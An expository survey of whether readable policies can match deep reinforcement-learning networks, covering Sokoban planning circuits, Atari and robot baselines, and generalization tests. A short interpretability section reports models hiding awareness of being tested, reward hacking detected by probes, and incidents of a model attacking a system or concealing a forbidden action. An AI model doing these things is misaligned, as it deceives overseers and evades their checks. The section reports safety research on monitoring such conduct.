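Some of the most detailed work of this kind on a game-playing agent concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network for such games whose three layers run three times before each move. Unlike MuZero, DRC has no explicit model of the game and no built-in search, yet it acts as if it plans. When researchers fed it the first screen ten times, giving it extra computation before it moved, it solved 4.7% more levels.

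*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether the network plans or only relies on learned habits. It defines planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result.

They guessed that the network would track two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, which are up, down, left, right and never. To test the guess, they trained *linear probes*, very simple classifiers that read a network's internal numbers. Each layer holds 32 numbers $g$ for every square, and the probe computes a score for each value $k$:

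$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

Each probe predicts the value with the highest score. A probe has only 160 weights, so it can't do much planning itself. Even so, the probes did far better than similar probes given the board instead of the network's activity. Adding the network's activity at the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

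When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the network first planned a short route, then replaced it with a longer one because the short route was blocked. Bush and colleagues could also steer the agent into carrying out new plans by writing them into the network's internal state. An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that the agent had learned to pace before acting, which gives its plan time to improve.

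### How the network builds a plan

Probes can find information in a network without explaining how it got there. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the planning in another DRC network to particular weights. The network's hidden state consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number for each square of the board. In many channels, a high number means that a box on that square will move in a particular direction. If the plan is to push a box down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is high on the first two squares and a "right" channel is high on the next two.

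Taufeeque and colleagues describe how the network fills in these *path channels*:

1. Some weights detect boxes, targets and the agent, and start short pieces of path beside them.
2. Other weights extend each piece a square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
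3. Obstacles produce negative numbers. The extension weights carry these back along the path, which erases a dead end and lets another route develop.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

They tested this account by damaging and editing the network. When they erased the information that the 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps, the network solved 57.6% fewer levels. The drop was 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels and 41.3% for a random set of 37 path channels, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. To test the third step, they made the negative numbers near a wall positive, and the network planned a path through the wall.

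They also tried to make the agent take a different action by rewriting its plan:

| What the researchers rewrote | Success with path channels | Success with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the boxes | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Plan for the agent | 53.2% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes did worse because they also relied on channels that only correlate with the plan. The channels for the agent's own path matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which lowers their score.

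The most striking result for the debate about replacement is that the network could be repaired without retraining. It had trained only on 10 × 10 levels and failed on a winding 16 × 16 one. Multiplying the weights that carry the plan forward by 1.2 made it solve this level and similar ones up to 25 × 25, and a factor of 1.4 worked on a 40 × 40 level. Supporters of readable programs value being able to change a policy in this way. The change was rather blunt, though, and the larger boards also required a substitute for the network's final layers that matched the original layers' choice of action only 77.9% of the time.

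Studying the weights also revealed a preference that probably wouldn't have shown up in test scores. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, so it should prefer short routes, but the path channels don't measure length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of that route meet first, and Taufeeque and colleagues could make it take the longer of two routes. They call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that uses its own internal reasoning to pursue a goal, which may differ slightly from the one in training. The difference is harmless in Sokoban but might not be in a more powerful agent, which is one reason safety researchers want to study networks' internals.

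The account is incomplete, since 21 of the 96 channels have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues found the main mechanisms in four other trained networks, but all had the same design. Sokoban also suits the method unusually well, because the board is a grid and the network's channels are grids of the same shape, while the forces in a robot's joints have no such layout. A supporter of replacement could add that people who know the algorithm can write it as ordinary code and discard the network. But such a program would leave out whatever the unlabelled channels contribute, and nobody knows how well it would play.

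### Reading larger networks

No readable policy can yet replace a language model, so studying the network is the only one of these options available for language models. Researchers have had to use coarser methods there than in Sokoban. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for translating a model's internal state, a list of numbers, into ordinary text. One copy of the model writes a description of the numbers, and a second copy tries to recover them from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the recovered numbers match the originals, so the description has to preserve information about them.

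Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions showed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which people couldn't have learned from reading its answers. But the training rewards accurate recovery and doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. Lipton's warning about plausible explanations therefore applies, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods.

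Probes also work on language models. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. It also reports that probes can detect this behaviour using so little compute that they can run all the time. Such a probe can flag reward hacking even if nobody understands how the model carries out the task.

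### The retreat from a complete account

Two leading research groups have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the change at Google DeepMind, where Nanda's team now picks problems that matter for safety and measures progress on them with experiments on current models. One reason for the change was Anthropic's work on a Claude model's awareness of being tested, where a simple adjustment to the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

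Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team used to aim mainly to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by breaking the network into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. Over the year before the announcement, the team moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

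Lindsey attributes the change to the needs of current safety work. People can often catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. The team has also put a lot of work into investigating incidents, where people want to know what a model was "thinking" when it attacked a computer system or tried to hide a forbidden action.

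The new priorities are discouraging for anyone who hoped that reverse-engineering networks would soon make it unnecessary to replace them. A monitor that catches many cases of cheating is useful, but an engineer can't use it to check every branch of a controller, as they can with a small decision tree.

Some researchers still hope to explain networks more fully. Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary design improvements, with the network's size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, believes that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, but presents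 this as a working hypothesis.

Tests of the usefulness of single neurons have had mixed results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons in language models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of Goodfire's findings to carry over to the leading companies' models, but notes that outsiders can't check this while the designs remain secret.

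If Cammarata is right, software could supply the labels that Wentworth says every large system lacks, and networks would lose much of their disadvantage against symbolic systems of the same size. But nobody could work through a list of billions of labelled neurons. In Lipton's terms, such a network would be decomposable but not simulatable, whereas a tree with a dozen well-defined tests can be both.

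## How much of the success required a deep network

People who cite DQN against readable policies could mean that a deep network is sufficient to play Atari games well, that it is necessary, or that it is the way to get a good player with the fewest resources. DQN's results support only the first claim. To show that a network was necessary, researchers would have had to try hard with simpler methods and fail, and to show that it took the fewest resources, they would have had to compare what each method required, including people's work.

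The claim that a deep network is necessary would weaken the case for readable policies more than any other. An engineer who wants to check every branch of a pump controller can still use a readable one when a network would also work, and may accept a higher development cost to do so. But if only a network can run the pump, the engineer has no readable controller to check.

Most of the evidence on whether deep networks were necessary comes from researchers who tried simpler methods on the same games and robots after the networks had succeeded.

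### A linear rival to DQN

The DQN study compared its network with linear learners that had trained on far less data. Liang and colleagues gave a linear learner the same 200 million frames per game as DQN. They also suspected that much of DQN's advantage came from how people had designed its network, so they copied three properties of that design into fixed features.

"State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning" starts with features that record which colours appear in each tile of the screen. DQN's convolutional filters respond to a pattern wherever it appears, so the paper adds features for relative positions, such as "there is a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one". In Pong, this raised the score from −19.2 for the best earlier linear features to 4.9, and to 10.9 with longer training. DQN also sees several frames at once, so the paper adds features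 that compare the screen with the one five frames earlier, which raised the score to 18.9. Finally, because DQN's small filters can pick out objects, the paper groups neighbouring pixels of one colour into blobs. This raised the score to 20.1, compared with 18.9 for DQN.

Over all 49 games, the linear learner was probably slightly worse than DQN. Liang and colleagues trained it 24 times on each game, and on average 41% of the runs beat DQN's reported score. If the two methods were equally good, the figure would be about 50%. The linear learner's median run met the standard for human-level play used for DQN in 20 games, compared with 29 for DQN.

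The comparison may also be biased toward DQN. For each game, Mnih and colleagues reported the score of the best version they tested during a single training run. Liang and colleagues used the final version from each run, even in Up'n Down, where performance in many runs improved steadily and then collapsed. DQN's training also used some knowledge of the games, because an episode ended whenever the player lost a life.

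DQN was also slower than the linear learner. On the same ordinary processor, it made about 5 decisions per second, while the linear learner made between 56 and 300. Running DQN on a graphics processor closed much of that gap. But these figures don't include the labour of designing the linear learner's features, and Liang and colleagues knew which features to design partly because DQN had already worked. The deep network may therefore have helped show what a simpler method needed, even if it wasn't necessary for reaching the scores.

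The linear learner is also no easier to read than DQN. It has 114,702,400 possible features, although most never occur. A Pong screen can have as few as six blobs, so a reader would add up about 60 weights for each action. Battle Zone can have 412 blobs, which allows about 250,000 features at once. Each weight has a clear meaning, but nobody could follow the sum. The result is evidence that depth wasn't necessary, but it doesn't show that a readable policy would have done as well.

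### Programs evolved from pixels

Some evolved programs for Atari are small enough to read. In *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018) limited each program to 40 operations, such as taking an average, finding a maximum or comparing two numbers. The inputs were the red, green and blue values of the screen's pixels, and the program played the action with the highest output. In each generation, the algorithm made nine randomly altered copies of the current program and replaced it with a copy that did at least as well, if there was one. It stopped after testing 10,000 programs.

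The evolved programs scored higher than all seven comparison methods, five of which used deep networks, on 8 of 61 games. The table shows how much results varied in some of the games that DQN and the linear learner also played. Test conditions differed somewhat between the studies.

| Game | Human tester | DQN | Linear learner | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 9.3 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 20 |
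| Kung-Fu Master | 22,736 | 23,270 | 34,076 | 57,400 |
| Centipede | 11,963 | 8,309 | 3,903 | 24,708 |
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 328 | 3,390 | 782 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,367 | 0 | 778 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,652 | 1,976 | 723 | 1,001 |
| Breakout | 31.8 | 401.2 | 46.7 | 13.2 |
| Star Gunner | 10,250 | 57,997 | 1,228 | 2,320 |

Reading the best programs makes their scores less impressive. In Kung-Fu Master, the program mostly repeats a crouching punch, with some sideways movement. One of the researchers tried this by hand and scored better than when playing normally. An early program for Centipede doesn't use the screen. It holds the joystick down and to the left and keeps firing, which works because few enemies reach that corner. Later versions dodge approaching enemies, then mostly return to the corner. The Boxing program does react to its opponent, which it traps against the ropes,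 but the program is harder to understand.

Wilson and colleagues also describe earlier work by Hausknecht and colleagues, who evolved neural networks to play the same 61 games using several kinds of input. Networks given the screen's pixels did best in five games, while those given a fixed stream of random noise did best in seven. A network given only noise can only learn a sequence of moves that happens to work. So a high Atari score doesn't prove that a program or network has learned to respond to the game.

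Evolution also didn't clearly need less experience than deep learning. Testing 10,000 programs for up to 18,000 frames each takes as many as 180 million frames, not counting the frames that the system skips. Wilson and colleagues believe that their method needs less computing time than deep learning, but they didn't measure this thoroughly.

### Robots that walk with simple policies

Simulated robots give stronger evidence against the need for depth. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used a policy that multiplies the robot's measurements $x$ by a table of weights $M$ to get the force for each motor:

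$$\text{forces} = M x$$

Their algorithm picks a random change δ to the table and runs two episodes, one with a small step in that direction and one with the opposite step. It does this for many random changes, then updates the table:

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\big[r_k^{+}-r_k^{-}\big]\,\delta_k$$

Here $r_k^{+}$ and $r_k^{-}$ are the returns from the two episodes, $b$ is the number of changes that the update uses, and σ is the standard deviation of the returns from those changes. If a change gives a return of 3,000 in one direction and 2,000 in the other, the table moves in the first direction. Dividing by σ keeps the steps from growing too large late in training, when a small change can make a good walker fall over. The algorithm also rescales the measurements so that those with large values don't dominate, and discards the least promising changes.

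The table compares the results with those of PPO and SAC, which, like DQN, is a deep method that learns from stored experience. The scores for the deep methods are approximate because Mania and colleagues read them off published graphs.

| Robot | Steps | Linear policy | Deep method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | 110 (PPO) |
| Hopper | 1 million | 3,047 | 2,300 (PPO) |
| Half-cheetah | 1 million | 2,345 | 1,900 (PPO) |
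| Two-legged walker | 1 million | 894 | 3,500 (PPO) |
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | 3,000 (SAC) |
| Two-legged walker | 5 million | 4,205 | 3,500 (SAC) |
| Half-cheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | 11,500 (SAC) |
| Four-legged ant | 10 million | 2,072 | 2,500 (SAC) |

The linear policies won at least half of these comparisons, but with long training SAC scored more than twice as much as the linear policy on the half-cheetah. The half-cheetah could therefore run without a deep network, though it may have needed one to run fast. The linear scores come from the settings that did best over three runs. With 100 runs per robot, the search succeeded about 70% of the time on most robots but only 20% on the two-legged walker.

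On the humanoid, usually the hardest of these robots, linear policies averaged a score of more than 11,500, the highest reported at the time. Half of the training runs reached 6,000 within 21 minutes on a 48-processor machine, while a popular deep method took about a day. Some of the humanoids moved by hopping on one leg, walking backwards or spinning. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests that these benchmarks may reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a reasonable way to walk. If so, the deep methods' scores on them are also weaker evidence of skill.

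These policies are simple to train but can be hard to interpret. Each of the humanoid's 376 measurements affects each of its 17 motors, so its table holds 6,392 weights. Ahmed and colleagues later used the same search for their robot controllers, but applied the weights to easily understood quantities that a language model had chosen.

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and removed the measurements. Each joint follows a wave:

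$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t)+\varphi_i) + b_i$$

The target position $q_i$ of joint $i$ swings around a centre $b_i$ by up to $a_i$, and $\varphi_i$ sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed while the leg swings forward and at another while it pushes. A standard controller turns the target positions into forces, and a search algorithm chooses the parameters, about a dozen per robot.

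On five simulated robots, these waves did about as well as PPO overall, better than DDPG and the linear policies, and worse than SAC. They had about 800 times fewer parameters than PPO's networks and 27,000 times fewer than SAC's. Training for a million steps took 2 minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with 10 for PPO and 80 for SAC.

Raffin and colleagues also built a controller for a real four-legged robot about the size of a cat. In simulation, SAC's policy walked at 0.81 metres per second and the waves at 0.55. On the real robot, SAC's policy sent jerky commands and managed only 0.04, while the waves reached 0.36, the fastest walk recorded for that robot. Raffin and colleagues deliberately trained SAC without the usual techniques for transferring a policy from simulation to a real robot, such as randomizing the simulator, so a network trained with them could have done much better.

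An engineer can read a policy made of waves well enough to draw every joint's planned movement before the robot takes a step. But the policy can't react when something pushes the robot, and it works only because people already knew that walking is rhythmic and built this in. A general network doesn't need rhythm built in, but people have to put more work into designing the reward and the actions, which Raffin and colleagues call the "cost of generality".

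### Who finds the objects

None of the robot policies had to interpret an image, and most readable Atari policies don't either. To judge whether a deep network is necessary, it helps to separate finding the objects from deciding what to do about them.

Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2018), in *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, tried to separate perception from decision-making without using object lists. A simple encoder stores pieces of screens that it can't yet describe. It represents each new screen by listing which stored pieces appear there. A network with one neuron for each action, between 6 and 18 in total, makes the decisions. Compared with much larger evolved networks on ten games, the system had the best score in two and the worst in five. The researchers stopped every game after 1,000 frames, or about 17 seconds, and didn't compare their system with DQN. Their results suggest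 that some of the decisions are simple, but not that 18 neurons could match DQN over a full game.

The evidence is stronger for agents that are given a list of objects. Delfosse and colleagues used PPO to train a small network, with two layers of 64 units, on the positions of moving objects. It matched or beat PPO trained on pixels in all eight games they tried. Much of what a pixel network does in these games is therefore perception. The small tree programs that Kohler and colleagues extracted for Atari didn't need to do this, because their inputs were objects that OCAtari had already found.

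Supplying those objects took a lot of human work. For the version of OCAtari that reads the screen, its developers wrote colour filters for each game, with rules about where each object can appear. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle and the score have the same colour, so the filter distinguishes them by position. For the faster version, the developers used the filters to track objects while humans, random agents and trained DQN agents played. They then looked for bytes of memory that changed along with each object's position, and altered those bytes to check. When they published the tool in 2023, the two versions covered 46 and 44 games.

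Neural detectors did much worse than the memory-reading method. Delfosse and colleagues scored each method by how closely the objects it found matched those found by the colour filters, counting both missed and false objects as errors. Averaged over seven games, the memory-reading method scored 94%, while two neural detectors scored 77% and 31%. In Tennis, the better detector scored only 40%. Atari objects are hard for such networks to find because they consist of very few pixels.

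Newer vision networks need less preparation. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used general-purpose vision networks and a few labelled examples to supply lists of objects to DreamerV3 and a similar agent. When the agents were allowed very little practice, the lists improved scores substantially in one group of games and made little difference in another. But this puts a deep network back into the system to recognise the objects.

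An object list can also be better than the full picture. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on screens from which they had removed everything except the objects. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents without the maze scored between 4,549 and 7,188, depending on how the objects were drawn, compared with 3,174 for ordinary screens. The maze stays the same throughout a level, so an agent could presumably learn where the walls are by running into them. In River Raid, removing the river made no difference in the normal game, but when the researchers straightened the river, the agents that couldn't see it scored about 2,800, compared with 6,689 for the agent with the full screen.

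So DQN's success is stronger evidence against removing deep learning from perception than against making the decisions readable. Even for perception, Atari is weak evidence that a deep network is needed, since colour filters and Liang and colleagues' blob features work there. The case for a network is much stronger when the input comes from a street camera.

### Unequal effort

Deep networks have also had far more attention on these benchmarks. Delfosse and colleagues searched for papers by keyword and found a growing number on Atari and on object-based reinforcement learning, but hardly any that combined the two. They attributed this to the lack of a suitable tool. In the same years, DeepMind's researchers trained DQN's successors on as many as 90 billion frames per game, far more than anyone has used in a search for readable programs.

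The lack of a strong readable player in the 2010s is therefore poor evidence that none could exist. Liang and colleagues used linear features to close most of the gap with DQN less than a year after its 2015 paper. Coding agents came close to PPO's median score across 57 games soon after researchers began to try them seriously.

But researchers moved to deep networks because the networks kept improving with more computation and new ideas, while the linear learner didn't lead to similar progress. No tree, formula or linear policy has matched Agent57 across the full set of games. Neglect of these methods may explain some of that gap, but it would be unreasonable to assume that it explains all of it.

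### The conditions of a fair test

A fair test would give readable and deep policies the same inputs. If a tree receives objects and a network receives pixels, a difference in performance could come from the policy or the input. Blüml and colleagues show that the input alone can have a large effect. They used PPO to train networks to play Pong from full screens, isolated objects or a list of numbers, and all of them scored a perfect 21. When the researchers made the opponent stop moving while the ball travelled towards the agent, the agent with isolated objects still scored 20, but the one with full screens fell to −4 and the one with the list of numbers to −21. The clearest design would therefore test both kinds of policy on both objects and pixels.

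Both sides should also have the same number of environment steps, including those spent on failed candidates and on training any teacher network. Steps aren't the only resource, so the test would also have to count computation, including that used to train an object detector or run a language model, and report how much work people put into features, filters and sketches. The ranking could depend on which resource is scarce. A random search that needs millions of steps may be the best choice for a simulated robot, where steps are easy to generate, but the worst for a real one.

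DQN's published results used the best version from one run, and Ahmed and colleagues reported the best single episode from each run. Both choices favour methods whose performance varies a lot. A better procedure would be to train each method many times, choose one policy from each run by a fixed rule, and test it on new episodes.

Finally, the test should include games that neither side has prepared for. Liang and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues each tuned their methods on nine games, Mnih and colleagues used five, and a language model's training data may cover all of them. DQN can start learning a new game from the screen with the same design and settings, while OCAtari needs someone to write filters first. New games would therefore be a hard test for object-based policies, and they are where a general network is most likely to need the fewest resources.

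Changing the rules of a familiar game would test whether the policy had learned a shortcut. Object-level input only partly prevents such shortcuts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that it helped PPO agents mainly when a game's appearance changed, and that many shortcuts remained when its mechanics changed.

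## Whether interpretable policies cope better when the task changes

Supporters of programmatic policies often claim that programs keep working on new tasks where neural networks fail. Verma and colleagues, for example, list "better generalization to unseen environments" among the advantages of short programs. If they are right, engineers have a reason to prefer a program even if nobody reads it. Researchers check the claim with *out-of-distribution tests*, running a trained policy on tasks that differ from the ones it trained on.

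Much of the evidence comes from three experiments, which used racing cars, a robot on a grid and a parked car. Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined all three in 2025. In two of them, modest changes to the networks' training removed most of the programs' advantage over the networks.

### Driving on unseen tracks

The racing evidence comes from NDPS, which finds a program by imitating a trained network. Three programs from each training track finished laps on two tracks they had never driven on. The networks crashed on all of these tracks, after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres on average.

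Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs survived because they drove more slowly. A car that has learned to take an easy track at full speed has had no reason to learn to brake for a sharp bend. To test this, they changed one number, β, in the networks' reward, which can be written as

$$V\,\big(\beta\cos\theta - |\sin\theta| - |d|\big)$$

Here $V$ is the car's forward speed, θ is its angle to the track, and $d$ is its distance from the centre line, with the edge of the track at 1. The reward is proportional to speed, so driving faster increases it only if the bracket is positive. For a car at an angle of 10° and 0.4 from the centre, the original β of 1 makes the bracket 0.98 − 0.17 − 0.40 = 0.41, so more speed brings more reward. With β = 0.5, the bracket is 0.49 − 0.17 − 0.40 = −0.08, so slowing down increases the reward.

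The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The last column counts the cautious networks that could complete a lap. Only those that had learned their training track were tested on the unseen tracks.

| Track | Programs | Original networks | Cautious networks | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
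| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

Of the networks that had learned their training track, 69% to 100% finished each unseen track, so the original crashes don't show that networks can't generalize. The four networks trained on Aalborg were also faster than the programs on all three of their tracks.

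However, more than half of the cautious networks never learned their training track. An engineer can discard those and train more, but can't tell in advance which of the 13 networks that learned G-Track-1 will crash on E-Road. Speed also doesn't seem to fully explain which policies can drive unseen tracks. On G-Track-1 the programs were 16 seconds faster than the cautious networks, yet all three programs finished both unseen tracks and some of the networks didn't. Three programs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

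Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that faster programs would have crashed too. If so, the programs NDPS found generalized partly because it was worse at maximizing reward. Nobody has tested this by finding a program as fast as the original network.

### From small grids to large ones

The grid experiments used LEAPS, which searches for programs that control the simulated robot Karel. The programs and networks learned on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells and then had to do the same tasks on grids of 100 × 100. The table gives the average return on the small and large grids, where 1 is a perfect score:

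| Task | LEAPS programs | PPO, whole grid | PPO with memory | PPO with last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb a staircase | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Top off markers | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Mark four corners | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
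| Harvest all markers | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The first three columns of results are from the original study. They are less favourable to programs than the usual summary suggests. The programs were perfect on the large grids in only two of the five tasks and failed completely in the harvesting task.

The programs and the first group of networks also had different inputs. A LEAPS program can check only a few facts about the robot's surroundings, such as whether the cell in front is clear. With so little information, a natural way out of a maze is to keep a wall on the right, which works in a maze of any size. A network that receives the whole grid as input can instead learn responses to particular layouts of a small maze, and those responses are useless in a large one.

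A drawback of the narrow view is that the robot's surroundings on a staircase can look the same whether it is going up or down. To deal with this, the original study gave some networks a memory (an LSTM, which carries information from step to step), but these were hard to train. Rajabpour and colleagues used a simpler network with the same narrow view and added the robot's last action to its input. This network solved four of the five tasks at full size in all 30 training runs. Harvesting still failed, with a score of 0.04.

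The new networks may have had an advantage, because in three of the tasks they trained from every possible placement of the robot and the goal. They are also barely opaque, since four yes-or-no facts and five possible last actions allow only 80 inputs, so the entire policy fits in a table with 80 rows. The experiment therefore shows that a policy doesn't have to be a program to work on a larger grid, but it provides little evidence about networks with millions of weights and rich inputs.

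### Parking in a tighter space

The third experiment used *state-machine policies*, a kind of program introduced by Inala and colleagues in 2020. The policy is always in one of a few modes. Each mode has a fixed action, and simple tests on the inputs decide when to switch to another. To leave a parking space between two cars, a simplified state machine might be:

```
mode 1: drive forward, steering left
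        if the car in front is within 0.30:  go to mode 2
        if the way past it is clear:         go to mode 3
mode 2: reverse, steering right
        if the car behind is too close:      go to mode 1
mode 3: straighten up, then finish
```

The current mode serves as a memory. Halfway between the two cars, the policy drives forward in mode 1 and reverses in mode 2, although the distances are the same in both cases. A reader can easily follow a machine with three modes, but the number of possible switches grows roughly with the square of the number of modes, from 6 with three modes to 380 with 20. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), the paper that introduced LEAPS, gives this growth as a reason state machines are hard to scale to more complex behaviour.

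Inala and colleagues' method learns the machine in two alternating steps. First, a teacher searches for action sequences that earn a high return while staying close to what the current machine would do. As in PROPEL, this constraint is meant to stop the teacher from finding behaviour that the program can't express. The method then groups the actions into modes and searches for tests that switch between them at the right moments.

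During training, the gap between the parked cars was between 12.0 and 13.5 units. In the test it was between 11.0 and 12.0, which leaves less room to manoeuvre. Rajabpour and colleagues compared 30 state machines with 15 networks trained by DQN, using 100 starting positions for each range of gaps:

| Result | State machines | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts solved, on average | 26% | 86% |
| Test starts solved, on average | 16% | 18% |
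| Runs that solved every training start | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Runs that solved every test start | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

DQN did much better in training but lost nearly all of this lead in the narrower gaps, where both kinds of policy did poorly on average. The evidence for the state machines is the two runs out of 30 that solved every test start. If DQN had the same chance of producing such a run, 15 attempts would still produce none about 36% of the time.

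The comparison favours state machines more when it includes only the runs that were perfect in training. Both of those state machines were also perfect in the test, while all six networks failed at least once. Choosing a policy by its training record would therefore have worked for state machines but not for networks. Eight runs are only suggestive, but this is the best evidence for programs in the three experiments.

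### Tasks that need a stack or a queue

Rajabpour and colleagues blame the benchmarks rather than concluding that programs have no advantage. In their view, the benchmarks require little that a network can't also learn. The racing language mostly combines standard control formulas, and the grid tasks require little more than reactions to the neighbouring cells. A better test would require something that is easy to write in a program but hard for a network to learn from data.

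They suggest the stack and the queue, two ordinary ways for a program to store a list. A stack returns the newest item first, and a queue returns the oldest. Networks with memory could represent both in theory but have trouble learning to use them. On their project page, Rajabpour and colleagues recommend programs for problems that need such structures.

Their example is a maze with corridors two cells wide. The robot no longer always has a wall beside it, so it has to keep track of where it has been. Breadth-first search solves this with a queue. The program puts the starting cell in the queue, then repeatedly takes out the oldest cell and adds its unvisited neighbours at the end. Because it reaches nearer cells before farther ones, the first route it finds to the goal is a shortest one. The same short program works in a maze of any size.

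FunSearch looks for a program by having a language model repeatedly rewrite the best ones found so far. After 21 rounds it had produced breadth-first search, which solved every test maze at both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100. PPO with a memory network averaged 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones.

The comparison isn't fair, though, because the task is meant for an agent that senses only the cells around it, while the winning program reads the positions of all the walls and the goal and plans the whole route before the robot moves. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that breadth-first search has to jump between distant cells, which a robot in a maze can't do, and they call the experiment a proof of concept. It shows that a program can express an exact algorithm that works at any scale, but not that a program would beat a network with the same information, which would require the kind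 of control they found missing in earlier studies. The language model had also surely seen breadth-first search many times in its training data.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Other evidence for programs is that deep agents learn *shortcuts*, rules that work in training for the wrong reason. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports one in Pong that researchers had overlooked for years.

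SCoBots are agents that choose actions using only named quantities. Each agent starts from a list of objects and applies functions written by people to calculate quantities such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. PPO trains a small network to choose actions from these quantities, and VIPER then trains a decision tree to imitate the network.

Delfosse and colleagues traced the tree's decision path in one Pong position and found that the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, and the correlation between their heights was 0.996 over 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been a more reliable signal than the ball itself.

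They then removed the opponent from the agents' input, though it kept playing. The ball was still visible, so a player watching it could have returned it easily. Both the SCoBot and an ordinary deep agent fell to about the level of random play. Importance maps had not revealed the problem in the deep agent, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that played properly.

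Delfosse and colleagues corrected this by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again. The retrained agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden, and its normal score was 17.5, compared with 17.2 before. Steeply angled shots were enough to get the ball past the opponent, even though the agent couldn't see it. An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that didn't depend on the opponent.

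This is good evidence that people can discover a shortcut by reading a policy, since the researchers learned which object to remove by reading the tree. But it counts against the claim that readable policies avoid shortcuts, because the tree had learned the same shortcut as the network. The correction didn't require a tree, since a network that takes a list of objects can also be trained without the opponent.

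### Simplified Atari games

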